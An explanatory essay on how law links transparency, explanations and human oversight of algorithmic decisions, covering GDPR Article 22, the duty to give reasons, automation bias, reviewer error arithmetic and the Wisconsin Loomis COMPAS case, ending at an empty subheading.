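# Transparency, explanation and human oversight of algorithmic decisions, and how law links them

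## Automated decisions, explanations and human oversight in law

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to produce scores, flags and recommendations that people use to make those decisions. Banks use it for credit applications, employers for recruitment, and public authorities for welfare benefits, visas, taxes and policing. Some systems apply fixed rules written by programmers, while others apply a model trained on past cases.

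Lawmakers and judges have responded by demanding that organisations disclose the system, give reasons to the affected person, and keep a human in charge. These demands may depend on each other, because an employee who cannot see how a system reached its result has little basis for correcting it. But an organisation can also use the employee's presence as a defence, arguing that it doesn't have to explain the software to anyone because a person made the decision. Some legal systems accept this argument and others reject it, and sometimes a single statute does both.

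According to MTR Legal's *Bank fined for GDPR breach*, a German bank's software rejected a credit card application from a customer with a high regular income and a good credit rating. When he asked why, the bank sent general information about its scoring procedure and nothing about his own case. He complained to Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, who fined the bank 300,000 euros in 2023 (City of Berlin, *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines*). Kamp said that companies that automate their decisions "are obliged to justify them in a valid and comprehensible manner" (IAPP, *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision making*). Hamburg's data protection authority later imposed a larger fine, 492,000 euros, on a finance company that had used algorithms to refuse credit cards to several customers with good credit and did not adequately answer them when they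 asked for the reasons (HmbBfDI, 2025).

Different people may need different information about a refusal like the one in Berlin. The customer needs to know which facts counted against him so that he can correct any errors, such as a missing part of his salary, or argue that accurate facts should not have mattered. A bank employee who handles his complaint needs the same facts, but she also needs to know what the score leaves out, how often it is wrong, and whether her managers will let her depart from it. Without that information, she can do little more than repeat the refusal. A regulator has to consider everyone else who went through the same system, so she needs records, test results and a description of the whole process. A judge needs enough information to tell whether the decision was lawful, and may first have to find out whether any person made it.

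### Disclosure, explanation and reasons

The Berlin bank gave the customer *disclosure*, which means telling people that an organisation uses a system, what data the system takes and how it works in general. He did not get an *explanation*, an account of how the system reached this particular output about him.

*Reasons* are the facts and legal grounds that a decision-maker offers to justify a decision, and they need not describe any software. A benefits office that writes "your savings exceed the limit" has given a reason, whether a clerk or a program did the calculation. An explanation can be complete without justifying the decision. A lender might show exactly how an applicant's postcode lowered the score, and the applicant could reply that a postcode is no ground for refusing credit.

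The distinction between explaining a decision and explaining a score is hard to maintain when the score is the only ground for the decision. If a bank refuses a card solely because the customer's score was low, "your score was low" is true but doesn't help the customer, who can learn more only from an explanation of the score. Kamp addressed both, stating that companies must justify the decision and that those affected "must be able to understand" it.

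How well a decision can be explained depends on the model. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* (Douglas, 2025) contrasts simple models that people can follow with complex ones that engineers must explain after the fact using a second technique. If a lender uses a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about income, employment and credit history, anyone can trace the path from the application to the answer. For complex models, Shapley values divide the output among the inputs according to how much each contributed, while LIME fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single case. Douglas treats both techniques as approximations with no guarantee of accuracy, and concludes that a right to explanation is workable only for models simple enough to read directly.

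That conclusion is probably too strong for a case like the Berlin one, where the bank could have started by naming the main factors behind the refusal. But the concern behind it is sound, because a bank that can identify those factors only through an approximation may in good faith give a customer a false explanation, and he will then contest the wrong point.

### Human oversight, before and after the decision

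*Human oversight* is supervision by a person who can understand, question, override or stop a system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions for human oversight from earlier research by Sterz and colleagues. The system must give operators a means to intervene. Operators must have the information they need to understand and evaluate its decisions. They must have real freedom to override it, and they must intend to use that freedom for the purpose of their role, which includes fairness to the people affected. An explanation helps operators understand a decision, but it doesn't give them the freedom to override it if their manager punishes overrides.

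It matters how large a part a human plays in the decision. In a *solely automated decision*, no human plays a meaningful part and the output takes effect by itself, as with the refused credit cards. In *decision support*, the software supplies a score, flag or recommendation and a person decides. In 2017, Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed a decision-support tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation.

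The two are hard to tell apart in practice because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. EDPS reports that the Durham officers frequently followed the tool's recommendation and treats this as a classic case of the bias. But frequent agreement is weak evidence by itself, since an officer may agree with a forecast after examining it carefully. A Polish example that EDPS also describes is stronger evidence because the obstacles to disagreement are documented. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. The algorithm was formally decision support, since advisers had the authority to change the category. But they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to use that authority, and some local managers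 discouraged or prohibited overrides.

EDPS concludes from such cases that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is running on its own and build its safeguards accordingly. This is advice on design and management, and EDPS states explicitly that it is not interpreting the law. A later checklist from EDPS (2026) includes training to counter "excessive trust on the system".

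Human involvement is *meaningful* only if the person has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. A *reviewer*, the person who checks a system's output, may do so before or after the output takes effect. The EDPS regards the period before as the most consequential, because the reviewer can still prevent the harm. Review at that stage takes more work, since someone has to look at every case. Later review takes less work but usually reaches only people who ask for it, and they cannot ask if they do not know that an automated decision was made. Later review therefore depends more on disclosure.

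### The older duty to give reasons

Public bodies in many countries had to give reasons for their decisions long before automated decision systems existed. In the European Union, this duty goes back to the founding treaties of the 1950s, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights now lists it as part of the right to good administration. National laws contain similar duties. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, for instance, requires an authority to state the main factual and legal grounds that led it to a written decision.

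The duty to give reasons has three purposes. It disciplines decision-makers, who must put a defensible ground in writing and may find that they have none. It lets the affected person judge whether to challenge the decision and on what grounds. It also helps courts review the decision, because judges can check whether the stated facts are true and whether the stated rule permits the result, but can do little with an unexplained refusal. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on how EU bodies' reliance on AI affects the duty, treats the second and third purposes as central.

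All three purposes suffer when an official adopts a score that she cannot explain. She can write reasons afterwards, but they may have little to do with why the case came out as it did. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* finds the duty to give reasons a useful starting point but unclear in several respects, and finds that neither data protection law nor the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, filled the gaps. The German statute has an older problem. It lets authorities omit reasons for decisions issued using automatic equipment if the circumstances of the case do not call for them. Legislators wrote this exception for routine mass notices, but it shows that the law can accept automation as a justification for giving fewer reasons.

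In the United States the equivalent protection is constitutional. Government may not deprive anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", which usually requires notice of what the authority intends and a fair chance to respond. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court held that officials had to give a family notice with reasons and a hearing before ending its welfare payments, and that the decision-maker had to state the reasons and evidence for the result. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much process is due by weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the likely value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost. An argument for disclosing how a scoring system works fits most naturally under the risk of error. These constitutional rules do not bind private banks, but a federal statute, the Equal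 Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants to the specific reasons for a refusal of credit, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

England and the other common-law countries rely on judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, rationally and by a fair procedure, without deciding the case afresh. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes impose one and judges imply one where fairness requires it. Under an older rule of judicial review that bears directly on software, an official given a discretion by Parliament must actually exercise it. The official may not hand it to someone else without authority or apply a rigid policy without considering the individual case.

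### Articles 13 to 15 and 22 of the GDPR

The duty to give reasons binds public authorities. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in full *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), applies to banks and employers as well. It places obligations on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and gives rights to the "data subject", the person the data are about.

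Under Article 22(1), a person has the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. Paragraph 2 allows a controller to take such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has given explicit consent. A bank would normally rely on the contract or consent exception.

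Under paragraph 3, a controller that relies on the contract or consent exception must provide safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Paragraph 3 does not cover decisions authorised by law. The authorising law must itself contain "suitable measures", which Article 22 does not list, so a tax authority's system may have different safeguards from a bank's. Under paragraph 4, controllers may use sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin in these decisions only with explicit consent or on the basis of a law serving a substantial public interest.

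Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, reads Article 22 of the GDPR as placing a human at two points. Paragraph 1 is worded as a right, but she reads it as a general prohibition, which a controller avoids by having someone review the output before the decision is final. Where an exception lifts the prohibition, a human intervenes only after the decision, and only if the person affected asks. The same standard applies at both points. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, which Levitina summarises, require the human to have the authority and competence to alter the result. They warn that a decision still falls under Article 22 if an employee routinely applies automated profiles without any real influence on the result.

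The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, but not in Article 22. The recital gives the refusal of an online credit application as an example of a solely automated decision, and its safeguards include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals help judges interpret articles but create no rights on their own, so lawyers have long argued about whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation.

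Those who think it does rely mainly on Articles 13 to 15, which deal with information. All three contain the same formula. The controller must tell the person about the existence of automated decision-making and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and the envisaged consequences of the processing. They differ in timing:

- Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person directly, and the information is due at that moment.
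- Article 14 applies when the data come from elsewhere, such as a credit agency, and in general allows a month at most.
- Article 15 applies whenever the person asks.

What the formula can mean depends on when the information is given. When data are collected, no decision exists yet, so a controller can describe only how the system works in general. By the time of an Article 15 request, the person may already have received a refusal, and Levitina, citing Custers and Heijne, notes that the answer can then include the rationale for the decision about that person. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since read "decision" in Article 22 broadly in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (Neiling, 2025). In February 2025 it confirmed a right to learn how an automated credit assessment came about (BvD-News, 2025). The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November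 2025.

Articles 13 to 15 refer to automated decision-making within the meaning of Article 22 and require controllers to provide information about its logic "at least in those cases". A controller that reads this narrowly will conclude that once an employee signs off on each output, the decision is no longer solely automated and the duty to inform no longer applies. Levitina points out that this reading is hard to police. If the controller says nothing about the software, the customer has no reason to suspect that the employee's part was a formality, and neither the customer nor the regulator is likely to find out. The words "at least" leave room for a wider duty, and the guidelines recommend informing people even when a human takes part, but only as good practice.

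The four articles also provide information only to the affected person. They do not specify what a reviewer must know, whether that reviewer looks at a score before the decision or reopens the case on request. Levitina observes that controllers and their reviewers may themselves be unable to find out or understand how the system works. A bank that buys its scores from an outside agency can be in that position, and then it has nothing useful to tell the customer or its own employee.

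## The argument that oversight depends on disclosure and reasons

An employee who cannot find out how a bought-in score came about can sign the refusal letter, but she has no way of checking it. Lawyers have built a general argument on this point. In steps, it runs:

1. A reviewer improves on a system only by correcting its wrong outputs and leaving its right ones alone, so she must be able to tell them apart.
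2. Telling them apart takes information about the system, such as what it measures and how often it errs, and information about the case.
3. The affected person knows facts that the reviewer lacks, but can supply the relevant ones only after learning what counted in the decision.
4. A decision has a justification only if some person can state the reasons for it and defend them.
5. A court can test only what is on the record.
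6. Human review, the affected person's chance to respond and review by a court therefore all depend on disclosure and reasons.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since an informed reviewer still needs time and authority.

Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, make this argument for public bodies in the European Union, calling detailed reasons "a pre-condition for any kind of human review". They describe an official who signs a decision after software has done the investigating, merely "pushing the final button". To check the result, she would have to search all the relevant databases by hand and then justify any departure from the output. They expect officials to do this only in exceptional cases. Apparent automation bias may therefore be a sensible response to how the office has arranged the work, and training officials to be sceptical won't change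 that.

Galetta and Hofmann propose that the reasons given in the decision itself should state that the authority used an automated tool, which data the tool took into account in this case, where the data came from, how the tool processed them and how its output affected the result. They put less weight on describing the system in general. French law has since 2016 entitled people to learn the criteria and weightings behind an algorithmic administrative decision, but Galetta and Hofmann find the early experience unpromising, because people may learn little about their own case from knowing how a system works.

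The reviewer also needs a basis for checking the output that is independent of the system. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. After long use, she may have come to see danger in the patterns the system flags, in which case her judgement is no longer an independent check. An explanation drawn from the model has a similar limit. It can show that the model relied on a low income, but not whether the income figure is correct.

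The affected person is often the one who knows that the information behind a decision is wrong. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Someone in Taylor's position who hears only that she failed a background check can do little more than protest. If she learns which entry counted against her, she may be able to show at once that it is wrong.

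She may need the same information to win in court. In a 2014 Dutch customs case, which Galetta and Hofmann discuss, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an authority's failure to hear someone leads to annulment only if a hearing could have changed the outcome. People who do not know what the outcome was based on will struggle to show that.

The requirement that someone take responsibility for the reasons is different because it would apply even to a system that never made mistakes. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) distinguish two reasons to value being able to contest a decision. It corrects errors, and it respects people as agents who can answer for themselves, whether or not the result changes. On the second view, an unexplained refusal wrongs the applicant even when it is correct. Someone who cares only about accuracy will reject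 that view and ask whether disclosure reduces mistakes.

### When a reviewer reduces errors

Simple arithmetic shows what disclosure would have to achieve. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no answers and a share *e* of them is wrong. A reviewer overturns a share *d* of the wrong answers, which corrects them, and a share *f* of the right answers, which spoils them. The share of wrong answers after review is

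*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only if *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, meaning that the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces.

The table applies this to 1,000 cases with 100 errors. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| *d* = 0.5, *f* = 0.03 | 50 | 27 | 77 |
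| *d* = 0.2, *f* = 0.03 | 20 | 27 | 107 |
| *d* = 0.4, *f* = 0.06 | 40 | 54 | 114 |
| *d* = 0.2, *f* = 0.01 | 20 | 9 | 89 |

A reviewer who catches half the errors and rarely changes a right answer removes 23 errors on balance. If she catches only a fifth of the errors and changes right answers at the same rate as before, she adds more errors than she removes. The system gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so review reduces errors only if *d*, the share of errors she catches, is more than nine times *f*, the share of right answers she changes. The required ratio is higher for a more accurate system. At an error rate of 2 per cent, *d* must be more than 49 times *f*.

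A high number of overrides therefore does not prove that oversight is good. A reviewer who overturned a random tenth of the answers would correct 10 errors and create 90.

Disclosure helps oversight only if it raises *d* by enough relative to *f*. Suppose the reviewer who catches a fifth of the errors receives an explanation with every output, and the explanations make her so much more suspicious that both rates double. She now catches 40 errors instead of 20, but the total errors after review rise from 107 to 114. An explanation that mainly stops her from changing sound answers, as in the table's last row, lowers the total to 89 even though she catches no more errors than before. Experiments are needed to find out which of these happens in practice.

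Disclosure to the affected person can also help by changing which cases reach the reviewer. Suppose the organisation tells people what counted against them, 100 of them complain, and 40 of the complaints are justified. The error rate among these cases is 40 per cent, so *d* needs to be only one and a half times *f*. Even the reviewer who catches only a fifth of errors now corrects eight wrong decisions and spoils about two right ones. The complaints will also contain facts that help her judge the cases better. This assumes that people with a good case complain more readily than others, which is doubtful where those people are ill, poor or unsure of the language.

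The calculation counts all errors equally, although wrongly stopping a family's benefits is usually worse than wrongly paying them for a month. It also assumes that someone can establish the right answer. An organisation can measure *d* and *f* only by thoroughly investigating a sample of cases, including cases where the reviewer agreed with the system. Some decisions, such as whether an illness is "serious", have no independent answer to check against, so anyone assessing them must rely mostly on the quality of the reasons.

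### Complements and substitutes

Law treats human oversight and explanations sometimes as complements and sometimes as substitutes. Economists call two things complements if each is worth more with the other, like a lock and its key, and substitutes if one can replace the other, like butter and margarine.

If human oversight and explanation are complements, a human's part in the decision counts only if that person was informed. A regulator who applied this view to a bank would ask what the employee knew about the score when she confirmed it, and would treat an uninformed confirmation as no human involvement. If oversight and explanation are substitutes, the human's presence removes the duty to explain.

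A rule that applies only to solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does, encourages organisations to treat human oversight and explanation as substitutes. If an employee's mere presence were enough to avoid the rule, an employee who spent 30 seconds on each of 1,000 cases would finish in a little over eight hours, while explaining 1,000 refusals would take far longer. The organisation would also have no reason to give the employee any information, since an employee without it works faster and agrees with the algorithm more often. Customers would then receive the least explanation when the employee contributed least to the decision.

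Baum and Laux attribute the difficulty to the law's wording. They distinguish a human who acts as a gate, and must approve every decision before it is issued, from one who acts as a switch, and can stop or change a process that otherwise runs by itself. They read Article 22 of the GDPR as concerned with whether a human was present in the decision chain, so a gate satisfies it even if the person approves everything. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. In their view, a well-prepared overseer who intervenes occasionally may protect people better than an employee who must click "approve" every time.

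That reading fits the wording of Article 22 better than it fits the data protection authorities' guidelines, under which a human without real influence on the result does not count. When the article is read with the guidelines, humans and explanations are complements. But outsiders rarely see what the employee did, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. The organisation benefits from keeping quiet if the customer has to show that the employee's part was a formality. If the organisation must instead show that it was real, it has to record what the employee saw, how long she took and when she disagreed. Passing the main points on to the customer then takes little extra work, and the organisation has less to gain from adding a human for appearance's sake.

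The limit matters because most tools assist people rather than replace them. Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that in the courts, the GDPR's right to an explanation would reach only "robot judges". The systems that courts and prisons use or test inform human decisions instead. Swedish authorities use one called OxRec to predict whether inmates will reoffend, and a pilot called ADELE predicts the outcome of cases for Italian and Bulgarian judges. ADELE gives judges a general description of how it works but cannot show how it reached a particular prediction. So both the judge and the litigant may lack an explanation, and the GDPR does not entitle the litigant to one because a judge is involved. The AI Act contains a separate right to explanation that covers some assistive systems.

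The same incentive has appeared outside data protection. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, left out systems in which a human played a role. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that this encouraged companies to say a system had a "human in the loop" without specifying what that person did.

### Legal reasons and causal explanations

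One objection is that the argument confuses two kinds of explanation. *What's in the Box?* (2021), a chapter by legal scholars and a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, distinguishes causal explanations from legal ones. A causal explanation describes the process that produced a decision, while a legal explanation, which is the kind administrative law requires, connects the facts of the case to the rule.

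The chapter's example is a Danish law that requires municipalities to compensate parents for earnings lost while caring at home for a child with a "serious, chronic or long-term illness". A municipality that refuses must identify the provision, state the child's diagnosis and explain why the illness does not qualify. Nobody expects it to describe what went on in the caseworker's brain, and such a description would be useless to the parent. *What's in the Box?* argues that the mathematics inside a model is useless in the same way. It concludes that authorities should keep meeting the standard that applies to human decisions, and that their officials should answer questions about a decision in ordinary language, however the decision was made.

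The objection is right about the form of an explanation. The parent wants to know why the illness is not "serious", and she can't learn that from a list of model weights. But the objection leaves open whether the official can give the legal reasons. As the chapter itself reports, Danish law requires the explanation to be truthful and to state correctly the grounds that support the decision. Suppose a caseworker uses software to find similar past cases, reads them and concludes that the illness is not serious. She can give true reasons without knowing how the software ranked the cases. Now suppose the software returns "not serious" with 81 per cent confidence, and she writes a paragraph to justify that result. The paragraph may cite the right provision and diagnosis, but it doesn't state the ground on which she acted. A parent or judge can't tell the two explanations apart without knowing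 what the software did. The objection therefore removes any general need to explain how the model works, but the authority still needs to disclose that it used one and how much the model influenced the decision.

The chapter also proposes a safeguard it calls an administrative Turing test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a machine's answers from a person's. A caseworker and a program each draft a decision on the same application. A senior official, who does not know which draft is which, finalises the more convincing one, and the final decision becomes part of the program's training data.

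This design matters to the argument about oversight because it could raise *d* without any explanation of the model. The official can compare two independent answers, and disagreement between them points to the cases that deserve attention. So the information a reviewer needs does not always have to come from the system. However, the design favours persuasive drafts, which may not be correct. If the child's medical file contains an error, both drafts will probably repeat it, and only the parent could notice. The design also saves no labour where a caseworker still drafts every decision, so an authority might prefer to use it on a sample of cases.

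### Rationalisation by people and by machines

A related objection is that human reasons deserve less trust than the argument gives them. An official who dislikes an applicant can refuse him and then find a respectable reason. Huq goes further, arguing that other minds are "just as much black boxes as are machine-learning instruments". People cannot observe how others think and often cannot explain their own conclusions. Machines need not be as opaque as critics suppose. Designers can choose models that are easier to interpret, keep tamper-evident records of what a system did, or change one input at a time and see whether the output changes. Huq concludes that a preference for human decisions cannot rest on their being easier to understand. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) suggest that the preference persists because people have an illusion of understanding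 human decision-making better than algorithmic decision-making.

Huq's comparison is persuasive against the claim that humans are transparent and machines are not, but much weaker against the case for disclosure. If officials rationalise, that is a reason to demand records and reasons from them, as the law has long done. A court can find that an official's stated facts are false, or that she treated two identical applications differently, without knowing what she was thinking.

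Software also changes the problem in two ways. First, finding one hidden ground is more useful, because a fault in a scoring model affects everyone it scores, whereas an official's private prejudice affects only the people she deals with. Second, an official who writes reasons for a score adds her own rationalisation to whatever the model did, so asking what she was thinking reveals at most that she trusted the score.

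Developers can also automate the rationalising. Galetta and Hofmann warn about tools that construct a possible reason for a system's output afterwards, because such a tool may have learned which grounds the law accepts and give those instead of the real ones. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe a choice between faithful explanations, which show how the system actually functioned, and merely plausible ones. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can be worse for a reviewer than none, because it gives her a good reason to accept a wrong output, which lowers *d*.

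### Access to evidence and audits

Some critics accept that oversight needs information but deny that explanations are the right kind. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, imagines a person who is told that her risk score was 0.73. She knows why the decision went against her, but she cannot verify the score, compare herself with similar applicants or find out whether a corrected entry would have changed the result. Stewart adds that even a person with evidence may have nowhere to bring a challenge, no standard by which to judge it, or no remedy if it succeeds.

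Stewart supports the argument with 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, of which 120 had ended. Claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 completed cases where they had obtained at least some evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had obtained none. Success included settlements of at least 50,000 dollars as well as court victories. All six claims against online platforms failed despite full access, because an American statute shields platforms from liability.

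The contrast is striking, but it is weak evidence that access wins cases. Stewart coded the cases alone and says that selection effects almost certainly explain part of the difference, since strong cases attract capable lawyers who are good at obtaining documents. In borderline cases, Stewart also recorded partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable allegation about the system, and claimants who can do that already have a better case. The figures are more useful for showing what information successful claimants had. In a case against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission showed from the pattern of results that hiring software was filtering out older applicants, and it obtained a settlement of 365,000 dollars. An explanation addressed to one rejected applicant might never have revealed the pattern.

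Stewart therefore proposes a right to alter a system's inputs and see whether the result changes, without access to its internal workings. A refused borrower could ask what would have happened if the missing salary payment had been included. Such a test would be equally useful to a reviewer inside the bank. But people must know which inputs exist before they can vary them, so the right would still depend on disclosure.

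Smith (2025) argues in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* that an explanation of why an authority refused someone a benefit may not reveal biased data or the influence of the private company that supplied the system. To find such problems, someone has to examine the system as a whole, and the person who was refused is badly placed to do that.

Huq would build the law around such examination. He tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" rather than a right to a human decision. The machine decision would have to come from a tool that does not rely on flawed training data and that meets the industry's common performance standards. Courts could enforce the right, although he leaves much of the detail open.

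Audits can reduce *e*, the number of wrong outputs, which explanations to individual reviewers cannot do, but they are poor at catching isolated mistakes. The background check that flagged Catherine Taylor, for example, could have passed a test of its overall accuracy and still have been wrong about her. Audits also require disclosure, but to an inspector instead of the customer, and the customer has to trust that the inspection took place. These proposals broaden the argument's second step, about the information a reviewer needs, more than they refute it.

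### Humans kept for show or to take the blame

The argument assumes that organisations put a human in the process to correct errors, but they may have other motives. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish between whether a human really influences a decision and whether one appears to. They use the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for cases where a human appears to have influence but has none. Designers call a feature skeuomorphic when it survives only as ornament, like the shutter click of a phone camera.

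Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the example of a clerk at an American motor vehicle office who turns a driver away because his proof of insurance is on his phone instead of on paper. The driver sees a person and supposes that a good argument might help, but the clerk has no power to make an exception, so the driver's effort is wasted. They also see a harm to the public, which cannot debate whether to automate a type of decision if it believes that people are still making it. Disclosure therefore serves a purpose that the six steps leave out, which is to tell people what the human can do so that they can decide whom to address.

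Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, explains why lawmakers are still drawn to human oversight. It is easy to require and to observe, since an inspector can confirm that a person signed. Koulu warns that, for the same reason, it may become "an empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights. Wilson and colleagues cite the policy scholar Ben Green's related criticism that such requirements let agencies escape responsibility for flawed algorithms.

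Responsibility may then fall on the employee because she signed, even though she could neither understand the output nor realistically reject it. In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) calls a person in this role a "human fig-leaf" and proposes seven criteria for telling when human involvement is meaningful. Fairness to the reviewer, as well as to the person affected, is therefore a further reason to insist on informed reviewers.

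Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, trace many failures to what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", from lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Lawmakers read such lists and assume that a human and a machine together will have the strengths of both. The combination may equally have the weaknesses of both, as with the reviewer who leaves 107 errors where the software alone left 100. Crootof, Kaminski and Price recommend that lawmakers first decide which of many possible roles the human will play, and then regulate the human and the machine as one system. The information a person needs depends on the role. For example, a person needs error rates to catch errors, but not to break bad news kindly.

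Huq doubts that the law should require human involvement. He accepts that people like Taylor have private information that could correct a machine's mistake. But he argues that a general right to human review may do more harm than good over time, and that appearing before an official who ranks applicants in a hurry can be more humiliating than dealing with a machine. He also cites Flint, Michigan, which stopped using a model that predicted the location of defective water pipes in 2018 under community pressure. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer defective pipes.

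Flint is a good example of how human judgement can make results worse, but the decisions there were about pipes. A person refused a benefit may have information to offer and has an interest in being heard. When a decision concerns a person, Huq's doubts about human review apply most strongly to uninformed reviewers, because they can neither use what the applicant knows nor improve on the machine. An organisation that cannot inform its reviewers might do better to remove them and say openly that the decision is automated. A bank that did so would owe its customers the Article 22 safeguards it had avoided by keeping the reviewers.

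## Secret risk scores in American courts and schools

A criminal court must keep its judge, whereas a bank can remove an uninformed reviewer and say openly that its decisions are automated. The judge therefore always has the final word when a court uses a risk score at sentencing. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote for the Wisconsin Supreme Court that a judge may use such a score even when neither the judge nor the defendant can find out how the software calculated it, as long as the score is not "determinative".

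Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences, alleging that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less severe charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The plea agreement dismissed the other charges but "read them in", which let the judge consider them at sentencing.

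The judge, Scott Horne, then ordered a presentence investigation report, which gives the court background on the offender. The report had results attached from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool that the company Northpointe designed to help prison and probation staff place, supervise and treat offenders. COMPAS uses information from the criminal file and an interview to compare the person with a larger group. It then gives scores from one to ten for three risks: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison.

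The prosecutor nevertheless asked Horne to treat the scores as factors in the sentence. Horne ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history, his record under supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized" suggested an extremely high risk of reoffending. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, the psychologist David Thompson, testified that judges had very little information about how COMPAS analysed risk and did not know whether it compared defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Northpointe treated the method as a trade secret and would not reveal how it weighed the factors. Horne refused the request. He said that he had used the scores only to corroborate his own findings and that without them the sentence "would have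 been exactly the same".

### The Wisconsin Supreme Court's reasoning

The state's court of appeals asked the state supreme court whether using the tool violated due process, either because Northpointe's secrecy prevented defendants from challenging the tool's scientific validity or because the tool took gender into account. Loomis also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence.

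Loomis based his secrecy argument on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the judge had based it partly on undisclosed information in a presentence report. A Wisconsin court had extended that principle to ordinary sentences, reasoning that no one is better placed than the defendant to correct the report. Bradley found the comparison imperfect because Horne and Loomis had received the same copy of the assessment. It listed 21 questions and answers, showing, for example, that Loomis had 12 previous arrests and had returned to custody on parole at least five times. He could check these answers against his record and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

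This covers the inputs but not the calculation. If someone had typed 12 arrests instead of 2, Loomis could have found the mistake, but he had no way of finding a programming error or a formula that gave arrests too much weight. He received the data about himself but no explanation of his scores.

The secrecy also left the lawyers and experts arguing about basic facts. Thompson testified that the risk scores depended only on a person's current age, age at first offence and criminal history. The Wisconsin Department of Justice disputed this in its *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent* (2016), noting that Northpointe's public guide also listed factors such as drug involvement and criminal associates. Loomis contended that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state contended that it only compared men with other men, which could have lowered his scores. The court never established which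 side was right. Bradley held that using gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on gender.

On individual sentencing, Bradley reasoned that COMPAS identifies groups of high-risk offenders, so a sentence determined by the score would raise a constitutional problem. But a judge who weighs the score with other factors can depart from it. She noted that Wisconsin's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with such scores in about 10 per cent of cases, and she expected judges to use their discretion in the same way.

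This led to the limits on using COMPAS. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The judge may consider them when deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but the scores may not be the deciding factor. The judge must also state other factors that independently support the sentence. The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate, because a judge who concludes that supervision in the community would be unsafe has usually decided on prison.

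The court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment to carry written cautions:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to prevent disclosure of how it weighs factors and determines scores.
- The scores rest on group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high-risk.
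- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

When Horne sentenced Loomis, he had seen the warning in the report but none of these cautions. Bradley upheld the sentence because Horne had discussed the crime and Loomis's record at length and had given the scores "little or no weight".

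### Considering a score and relying on it

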